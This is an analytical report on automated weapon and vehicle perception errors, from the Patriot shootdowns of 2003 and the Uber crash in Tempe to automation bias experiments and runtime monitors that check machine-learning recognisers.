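Eleven days after the Tornado, two U.S. Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, radar interference caused Patriot to report a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found one of the F/A-18s, and the pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died.

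Central Command published a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also marked the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected the plane and made the same mistake, concluding that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

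The accounts differ on whether the software misclassified a real aircraft or created a track where there was no object, and on whether anyone meant to fire. The difference over whether there was an order to fire may be smaller than it looks, because Hawley calls the instruction to make the launchers ready "tantamount to an order to engage", and an official summary could have recorded it as one.

His account also explains how trained operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left unexplained. A track created by interference could have had a missile's speed without any aircraft flying that fast. But in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley came closer to the official version, writing that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data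 to establish the exact causes of these accidents. Interference is therefore a plausible explanation from a well-placed specialist, but the public evidence is not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

The agreement between the batteries may have been weaker evidence than it seemed. If the same interference affected both radars, or if the command centre's missile label influenced how the crew of the battery near the front read their screen, the extra report added little evidence.

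An Army board of inquiry concluded that enough evidence had been available after the launch to abort the engagement, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the director had acted as the Army trained him to. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the main phase of the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were wrong. It is tempting to conclude that Patriot misidentifies 18 percent of what it sees, but the figure measures something else:

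| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft? | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| What share of coalition sorties ended in a Patriot shootdown? | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% |
| What share of Patriot's observations of friendly aircraft led to a shootdown, if there were 2 million? | 2 of 2,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The figure of 2 million is illustrative, because the Defense Science Board says only that the possible number of observations was "in the millions". The sortie figure is also imperfect, because some aircraft flew where no Patriot radar could detect them and others passed several batteries.

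The 18 percent depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. The same two mistakes would have been 2 percent of the engagements if Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, and 100 percent if Iraq had fired none. The software could have been equally likely to misidentify a friendly aircraft in each case. The sample is also small, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval around 2 in 11 runs from about 2 to 52 percent. Even that interval assumes the engagements were independent, which is doubtful for batteries with the same software and training.

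None of these fractions measures how often Patriot was wrong about a track, because they leave out false tracks that nobody fired at. The broadcaster CBS-11 reported hundreds of false missile tracks. If that is right, the software made far more mistakes than the two shootdowns suggest, and something prevented nearly all of them from causing a launch. CBS-11 also reported that both downed jets had appeared as ballistic missiles, but the British board, which had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

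Counts of aircraft lost can also miss wrongful launches. On 22 December 2024, the American warship USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025). A count of losses would include only the jet that was destroyed. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

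Patriot's low firing threshold also had benefits in 2003. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. To judge the threshold fairly, one has to weigh these results against the deaths of the three airmen.

### A driverless car that did not brake

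On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The car's software, like that of an automated weapon, had to identify an object, predict its path and decide whether to act. The published record of the crash is far more detailed than any for Patriot.

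The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software concluded about the woman in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
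| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors reported no fault, and the car detected the woman early enough to avoid hitting her. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict that she would keep walking across the road because of how it handled changes in her classification.

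Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, so after each change the software had to start again. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The discarded positions would have shown the woman moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever class the software gave her.

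#### The one-second pause

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an imminent collision. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies, a feature the company called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but she received no alert that it had begun. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards her phone for most of those last seconds.

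Uber had introduced the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It had some reason to worry about being hit from behind. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

The threshold formula also applies to braking. If a needless emergency stop does a hundredth of the harm of hitting a pedestrian, the car should brake hard once the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 percent. Uber's software followed a different rule. If the danger remained after the pause, it braked hard only if doing so within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if its estimated chance of hitting someone was 100 percent.

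A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that removing the pause alone would have helped only a little. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began, and it hit her at 39 mph. Uber's software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had started to brake at once within that limit, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The software had already missed its best opportunity to brake, in the four seconds before the pause.

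Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably optimistic.

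### Which design choices turned doubt into action

The Patriot batteries and Uber's car both had poor evidence about an object, but their designers had chosen opposite ways of handling uncertainty. Patriot's criteria were so broad that the system gave an object with an ambiguous flight path a definite missile label. The system also treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of an attack, and the self-defence rules then permitted the crew to fire. In the F/A-18 case, according to Hawley, automatic mode made a launch the default as soon as the launchers were ready.

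Uber's design led the car not to act when its software was uncertain. The software treated an unknown object as stationary and discarded the object's tracking history each time it reclassified the object. When it detected the emergency, it waited before acting. A pause would probably have saved the Tornado, but in Tempe it made the collision worse. Designers therefore cannot make a machine safe just by programming it to wait when uncertain, because the safer default depends on whether acting wrongly or failing to act would do more harm.

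The Army later changed Patriot's default with a feature called "Weapon Safe". It prevents automatic launches, as putting the launchers on standby had done, but also requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so making the launchers ready no longer amounts to an order to fire. Armed Forces Journal describes it as a step back from full automation. Hawley accepts, however, that a large missile attack could overwhelm people who have to approve each shot, and that defending against one requires a high level of automation.

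Immediately after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly shootdown much less likely, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to request permission. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the order was never tested.

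According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber made its car quicker to act by removing the pause, letting the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and keeping an object's history when the software reclassified it. Uber also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to stay on. It then replayed the sensor data from Tempe through the revised software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian about 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is evidence that the original sensor data was good enough, but weaker evidence that the new software would cope with an unfamiliar situation, because Uber ran the test itself on a case it had already studied.

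Uber also told investigators that removing the pause had not caused more false alarms. This is weak evidence that the pause had been unnecessary, because the new tests were much easier. When testing resumed in December 2018, the cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, while the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45 mph.

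## Why human supervisors miss the machine's errors

The Patriot batteries and Uber's test car each had a person who could have stopped the machine's mistake but didn't. Psychologists call this kind of failure automation bias and have studied it for decades, mostly in aviation.

### Two forms of automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for the Georgetown University research group CSET, separates two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong directions from the machine, as the Patriot crew did when they fired at the Tornado. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike may have made an error of omission.

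Errors of omission are harder for an operator to catch than errors of commission because there is no claim on the screen to check. The operator has to notice the problem some other way, which in Tempe meant looking at the road.

Relying on a machine is often sensible, and someone who follows a machine that turns out to be wrong isn't necessarily biased. Suppose an operator must decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and both are equally likely beforehand. The operator alone would be right with probability p and the machine with probability q, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

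chance that the machine is right = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When an operator and a machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, the machine is more likely to be right if it is the more accurate of the two. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, the operator is right 77 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the machine is right in 85 percent of their disagreements. The operator should then normally defer to the machine, even though this will be a mistake in the other 15 percent. Bias begins when people defer more than the machine's accuracy justifies.

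But the machine's accuracy depends on the conditions. Simpson said that the accuracy of the Air Force's experimental recogniser fell to 25 percent. At that level, the machine would be right in only 9 percent of its disagreements with the operator, who should nearly always overrule it. However, the recogniser's confidence did not reflect the drop in accuracy.

### Why people stop checking

People learn to trust a machine by watching it succeed. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023), a law article that reviews the psychology, reports that the more reliable a system is, the more likely its supervisors are to trust it too much. Similarly, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, discussed in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an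 aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Supervisors also have few chances to learn from rare errors. If a machine misidentifies 1 track in 1,000, an operator who has watched 500 tracks has a 61 percent chance of never having seen a mistake (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The operator's trust in the machine is then based on real experience, but that experience may come entirely from ordinary conditions.

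Cars provide a civilian example. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried Autopilot before the first fatal American crash involving the system in 2016. According to CSET, he wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The American road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

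Divided attention makes checking harder. Coco reports that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when they have to do manual tasks while monitoring it, and also when the machine leaves them little to do. A missile crew may experience both conditions in one shift. Busy supervisors lack the time to check the machine, and idle ones lose the habit of checking it.

Time pressure limits which checks are possible, and the crew who shot down the Tornado had only one minute to decide. But people also accept a machine's errors when they have plenty of time. The British Post Office believed a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches. CSET treats this as a case of automation bias.

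The display can also hide the reason for doubt, as Patriot's does by showing only the label "hostile". Recognisers built with machine learning can make this worse. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Robustness* that recent advances in machine learning have often made it harder for observers to understand why a system produces its output, or to predict when a change in conditions will affect that output.

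Showing more information doesn't always help. When ice disrupted the speed measurements of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the crew put the aircraft into a stall. The computer warned them of the stall, but it also gave so many other alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research on AI advice in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. Designs that prompted people to verify the output themselves were more effective.

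### Experiments with people and machine advice

In an influential experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing the same task with and without a computer aid. According to Coco's summary, people with the aid did better than those without it when it worked properly, but worse when it made a mistake, although they were free to ignore it. An aid can therefore improve average performance and still make people worse at handling its failures.

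Related experiments found that pilots relied too much on automated systems, such as those that detect engine fires, even after learning that the systems could be wrong. Experience is not enough to prevent automation bias either. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which Coco cites, found that experts as well as novices show the bias, and that people may or may not be aware of it.

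#### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

These older experiments mostly concerned cockpits. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some of the features hidden.

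In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

The people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

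The curve measures willingness to switch, which is not the same as automation bias, because the advice was often right. The estimate for the most knowledgeable participants, at the curve's upper end, is also uncertain because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

A closer measure of good judgement is how often switching answers corrected a mistake. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those who knew least about AI corrected a mistake in only about half of their switches, the same share they would get by guessing and then following random advice indiscriminately. For those who knew most, the share was nearly 70 percent, so they were better at choosing which advice to follow.

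#### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves.

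| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the young members of the public to follow wrong advice. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while that description had almost no effect on the young members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training in AI may explain why the two groups differed.

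Other explanations are possible. The public scored 52 percent in practice on a task with two possible answers, little better than guessing, so they had less reason to defend their first answer. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for nationality. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

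The last row of the table seems to show that both groups were very reluctant to follow good advice, but the number of trials suggests a problem with this measure. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. According to the paper, the analysis covered only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and advice that was right half the time, this should have left about 262 trials, but the paper's table lists 516.

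The analysis therefore appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer after receiving correct advice would then count as having rejected the advice. If so, the 44 percent figure greatly overstates "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Including these trials would also make the figures for automation bias too low, because wrong advice cannot mislead someone whose answer is already wrong.

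People in both groups followed the AI about as readily as they followed the human analyst, and the small differences were not statistically significant. In the full survey of 9,000, people were more willing to follow a human than an AI if both were well tested, but more willing to follow the AI if both were still in testing. Much of what these experiments measure may therefore be a general readiness to take advice, whether from a person or a machine.

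Participants also made their own judgement before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the machine's label first, which probably makes independent judgement harder. The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### Hawley on the Patriot crews

In 2004, Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked in an email how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who had warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot's automatic mode. His employer, the Army Research Laboratory, then investigated the human role in the shootdowns.

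Hawley argues that the Army had given its crews a job that people do badly. Watching for a rare event is tiring, and an operator who has not been controlling the engagement lacks a current picture of the sky. When something unusual happens, the operator has to work out what the machine has been doing before judging whether to stop it. In the Tornado case, the crew's harder task was building a picture of the sky within a minute. They noticed the track at once, so a lapse of attention does not explain their mistake.

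After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army was pleased with Patriot's performance. It assigned less experienced crews and shortened their training, on the common assumption that a more automated system can be run by less skilled operators. Hawley thinks a more automated system needs more skilled operators, because someone who steps in only when the software fails has to know how it reaches its conclusions and where it is likely to be wrong.

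The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew passes a rote drill by carrying out the correct steps in the correct order, which prepares them for situations the instructors have anticipated. Hawley calls the resulting skills brittle in the same sense as the software. Human supervision is then weakest in the situations where it is most needed.

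Hawley calls the result a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. The machine still needs a person to intervene at critical moments, but long periods of monitoring leave that person poorly prepared to do so. American policy on automated weapons has long required "positive human control", but nobody has clearly defined it. In his experience, officials treat the requirement as met if someone is sitting at the console.

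After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and began teaching crews to question its classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still left their Patriot jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

Hawley had unusual access to the crews, and he made his main predictions 11 years before the shootdowns. But his account doesn't measure how much each cause contributed or show how much better a crew with longer training would perform. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little may interfere with it during a large missile attack.

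### Patriot and Aegis

CSET compares Patriot with Aegis, the U.S. Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. The machines offer similar levels of automation:

| What the machine does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the crew | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Labels tracks itself | Separate sets of rules that the crew can switch on | Automatic identification mode |
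| Proposes targets for a person to engage | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| Fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic mode |

The Army and Navy used their automated air-defense systems, Patriot and Aegis, differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning and advised having as many aircraft as possible investigate a contact that did not reply.

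CSET concludes that the Army had biased its crews towards trusting the machine, while the Navy had biased its crews towards human judgement. This fits some of the 2003 incidents, in which Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong identification. The Army's crews were allowed to disagree with the machine, but their training discouraged them from doing so.

The contrast between the Army and the Navy is less sharp than CSET suggests. The Navy manual told sailors that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy" if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. A sceptical Navy crew and a trusting Army crew could therefore reach the same wrong decision. The comparison also rests on manuals and a few accidents. In addition, a warship has more people to identify tracks than a Patriot control station, which has two operators. In December 2024, a month after CSET published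 its paper, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at the two friendly jets over the Red Sea.

### USS Vincennes: when the machine was right

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew reported it as a military aircraft that was descending, which made it look like an attack.

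The ship's crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark. People under stress can mistake what they expect to see for what the display shows.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected the system's output. The earlier CSET paper says that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which fits a misreading better than distrust. The difference matters because someone who rejects a correct reading needs a better understanding of when to trust the machine, while someone who misreads it needs a clearer display or a colleague who checks the numbers.

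Either way, the machine was not the weak part here, and the person supervising it introduced the error. A simple formula shows when a supervisor helps. Write m for the chance that the machine is wrong, a for the chance that the supervisor accepts a wrong output, and b for the chance that the supervisor replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Then:

error rate with a supervisor = m × a + (1 − m) × b

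Suppose a machine is wrong with probability m, and its supervisor accepts a wrong output with probability a and spoils a correct one with probability b. The combined error rate is then ma + (1 − m)b. The first term covers automation bias, and the second covers failures like the one on the Vincennes. The supervisor reduces errors only if the combined rate is less than m, which means that b must be less than m(1 − a)/(1 − m). If the machine is wrong 20 percent of the time and the supervisor catches half of its errors, the supervisor helps as long as they spoil fewer than 12.5 percent of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong only 1 percent of the time and the supervisor still catches half of its errors, the limit is about 0.5 percent.

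So a supervisor who would greatly improve a poor recogniser could make a good one worse. But the formula counts all errors equally. A supervisor who mostly prevents wrongful launches may be worth having even if they cause a larger number of less harmful mistakes.

### What let Petrov doubt the alarm

In 1983, Soviet early warning systems reported what appeared to be incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the response, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm and did not act on it. Coco presents him as the opposite of the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado.

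In interviews years later, Petrov said that the system had reported only a handful of missiles, while he expected a real American first strike to involve far more. He could therefore test the system's conclusion against an expectation he had formed independently of it. He could make this comparison because the system reported the number of missiles and not just a label such as "attack".

The rarity of real attacks also supported his judgment that the alarm was false. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a real attack on any given night was one in a million and the system gave a false alarm one night in a thousand, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A Patriot crew in a war zone where Iraq was firing missiles could not dismiss an alarm so easily.

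The consequences also favoured waiting. Reporting a false alarm as real could have contributed to a nuclear war, so even a fairly probable attack might not have justified a report. The Patriot crew, by contrast, thought they themselves would die if they waited and were wrong.

Petrov was helped by having an independent reason for doubt that he could compare with the machine's report, and by being in a situation where holding back was the safer choice. His success doesn't show that people should generally trust their own expectations over a machine. The crew of the Vincennes also relied on their expectations when they interpreted the evidence, and expecting an attack misled them. People remember Petrov because his doubt was correct, but an officer who reasoned the same way during a small but real attack would have made a serious mistake.

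### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the U.S. military during the war with Iran that spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

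An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's reporting, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Officials discovered the problem only when they examined the intelligence more closely, shortly before the operation was due.

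CNN relied on unnamed sources. Four described the move to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Other outlets, including The New Republic in *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, repeated CNN's story without independently confirming it.

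If the account is accurate, the analyst made an error of commission by passing on a wrong answer from the machine. The officials who received the report may have made a different mistake, trusting what looked like an analyst's work because they did not know about the chatbot. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that the AI had put the findings into a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Training officials to be sceptical of machines would not have helped those who were unaware of the chatbot unless someone had also told them about it.

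Human review prevented the operation, but only after the military had begun to act. The officials found the error by going back to the underlying intelligence, which a Patriot crew with a minute to decide could hardly do. Staff with more time may still feel pressure to rush. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials said AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to work faster, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. Officials also told CNN that the government had no single set of standards for verifying these tools' output.

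## How a machine can check its own perception

A built-in test finds a dead component by checking whether it responds correctly. It can't find a false perception when every component passes, as when the Patriot battery classified the Tornado jet as a missile. Catching that kind of error requires a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether to trust another component's output.

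To detect an error, a monitor needs information that the error has not corrupted. On Lion Air flight 610, the right-hand vane provided such information about the left-hand sensor, but the second resolver inside the left-hand sensor probably did not. Monitoring methods differ mainly in where they get this information, and each fails when the error also corrupts that source.

### Plausibility checks

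One method, the plausibility check, compares a track or a series of identifications with rules about how real objects behave. A lorry cannot move 500 metres in a second, for example, or turn into a bus and back again. If the track or series breaks a rule, the check raises an alarm.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors of this kind for driverless cars and other robots. One, by Kang and colleagues, looks for objects that keep appearing and disappearing from one video frame to the next. Another, by Chen and colleagues, learns from data how large a detected object normally looks in each part of the picture and how its label normally changes over time. Checks like these would probably have raised an alarm in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman crossing the road.

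Plausibility checks miss any false perception that fits their rules. The Tornado really was descending fast, so its movement did not contradict the label "missile". A constant sensor bias also passes, because it shifts a whole track without making it jump.

### Comparing different sensors

A second sensor can supply independent information if it works on a different physical principle or has its own mounting and calibration. A monitor uses one sensor's report to predict what the other should measure, and raises an alarm if the actual measurement differs too much. For example, a correctly aligned radar would expose the error of a camera mounted one degree off.

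Ferreira and colleagues describe a system that uses laser ranging to check whether the shapes a network has marked in a camera picture match the real surfaces in front of the car. Another compares the detections from two cameras with similar views. If an object appears in only one set, the software may have missed it in the other. This is valuable because most monitors check only what a recogniser reports, so they can't catch objects it misses.

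Comparing two sensors works much less well for identifying an object. A laser can confirm that a solid object seven metres long is at a certain place, but not whether it is a launcher or a civilian lorry. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that simple sensor signals are not adequate for monitoring a pure classification task. Fog or jamming may also degrade both sensors at once. When two sensors disagree, the difference alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

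### Majority voting and common causes

With three sensors, the system can go with the majority. Suppose each one gives a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Write p for 0.01. The chance that two particular sensors are wrong and the third is right is p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three sensors are wrong with probability p³, so:

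wrong majority = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent

Voting has made errors more than 30 times rarer. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a common cause that makes all three fail together. That happens with probability 0.001. The remaining failures, with probability 0.009 per sensor, are still independent:

wrong majority = 0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124, or about 0.12 percent

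The common cause now accounts for four-fifths of the wrong majorities, and adding more sensors barely helps:

| Number of sensors | Wrong majority if all failures are independent | Wrong majority if a tenth are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Adding more sensors cannot bring the error rate below 0.1 percent, the rate of common-cause failures. To go lower, designers have to remove the common cause, for instance by buying sensors from different makers or calibrating them on different instruments. The figure of a tenth for the share of failures with a common cause is invented, and the real share is hard to measure because such failures are rare.

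A vote can also reject the correct reading. If a repair company calibrates two of three sensors with the same wrongly set instrument, the two biased readings will agree and outvote the correct one.

### Disagreement among several networks

Developers can apply the same idea to software by training several recognisers separately and giving each the same picture. The monitor measures how much their answers differ and raises an alarm if the difference is large. Ferreira and colleagues write that the members of such an ensemble should be good, independent and sufficiently numerous. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs less training because it uses only one network. It runs that network repeatedly with randomly chosen parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies. Both methods need several computations for each picture, which may be too slow or use too much power for a small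 weapon.

Independence is hard to achieve because the networks usually learn from the same pictures. With the radar pictures that Shaya tested, for example, five networks could all learn to rely on the ground around the vehicles and then agree on the same wrong answer in a new landscape. Their agreement would make that answer look more reliable than it is.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

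Out-of-distribution detection compares each new input with the training data. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) brightened or darkened every pixel in the pictures given to a network that steered a simulated car. On a scale of 0 to 255, the steering became unsafe at a shift somewhere between 40 and 80, and at 120 it no longer worked. They propose a simple form of detection that measures how much the spread of brightness in a new picture differs from that in the training pictures and, beyond a set limit, halts the system or gives control to a person. This could detect an overexposed picture, but not an unfamiliar vehicle whose picture had the same mix of light and dark pixels as that of a familiar one.

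Most detectors therefore use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before it scores the classes. Write e(x) for the features of input x, μ_c for the average features of class c in the training data, and Σ for a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together. A common score, the Mahalanobis distance, is:

score(x) = smallest value of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ over all classes c

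If the features vary independently, the monitor can calculate a picture's distance from a class by squaring each feature's difference from the class average, dividing by that feature's variance, and adding the results. Suppose a network has two features, with variances of 4 and 1. Launchers average 10 and 4, and lorries average 6 and 8. A new picture has features of 14 and 7. Its distance is 4²/4 + 3²/1 = 13 from launchers and 8²/4 + 1²/1 = 17 from lorries, so its score is the smaller distance, 13. If 95 percent of familiar pictures score below 6, developers might set the threshold there, and the monitor would flag this picture.

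Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the recogniser from separate ones wrapped around it. A built-in detector is more efficient, but its performance depends closely on the recogniser's. A separate one gives an independent judgement but needs more computing. Mislabelled training pictures can weaken either kind. In a study they review, unreliable labels clearly reduced the performance of 20 detection algorithms, many of which could not tell a misclassified familiar picture from an unfamiliar one.

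### What the detectors catch

Researchers usually report how many unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold lets 95 percent of familiar inputs through. The false-alarm rate is then 5 percent by definition. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors with a network called EVA02-L, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and is right about 91.5 percent of the time. The results below are for whichever detector did best on each collection of unfamiliar photographs:

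| Unfamiliar photographs | Caught | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 83.1% | 16.9% |
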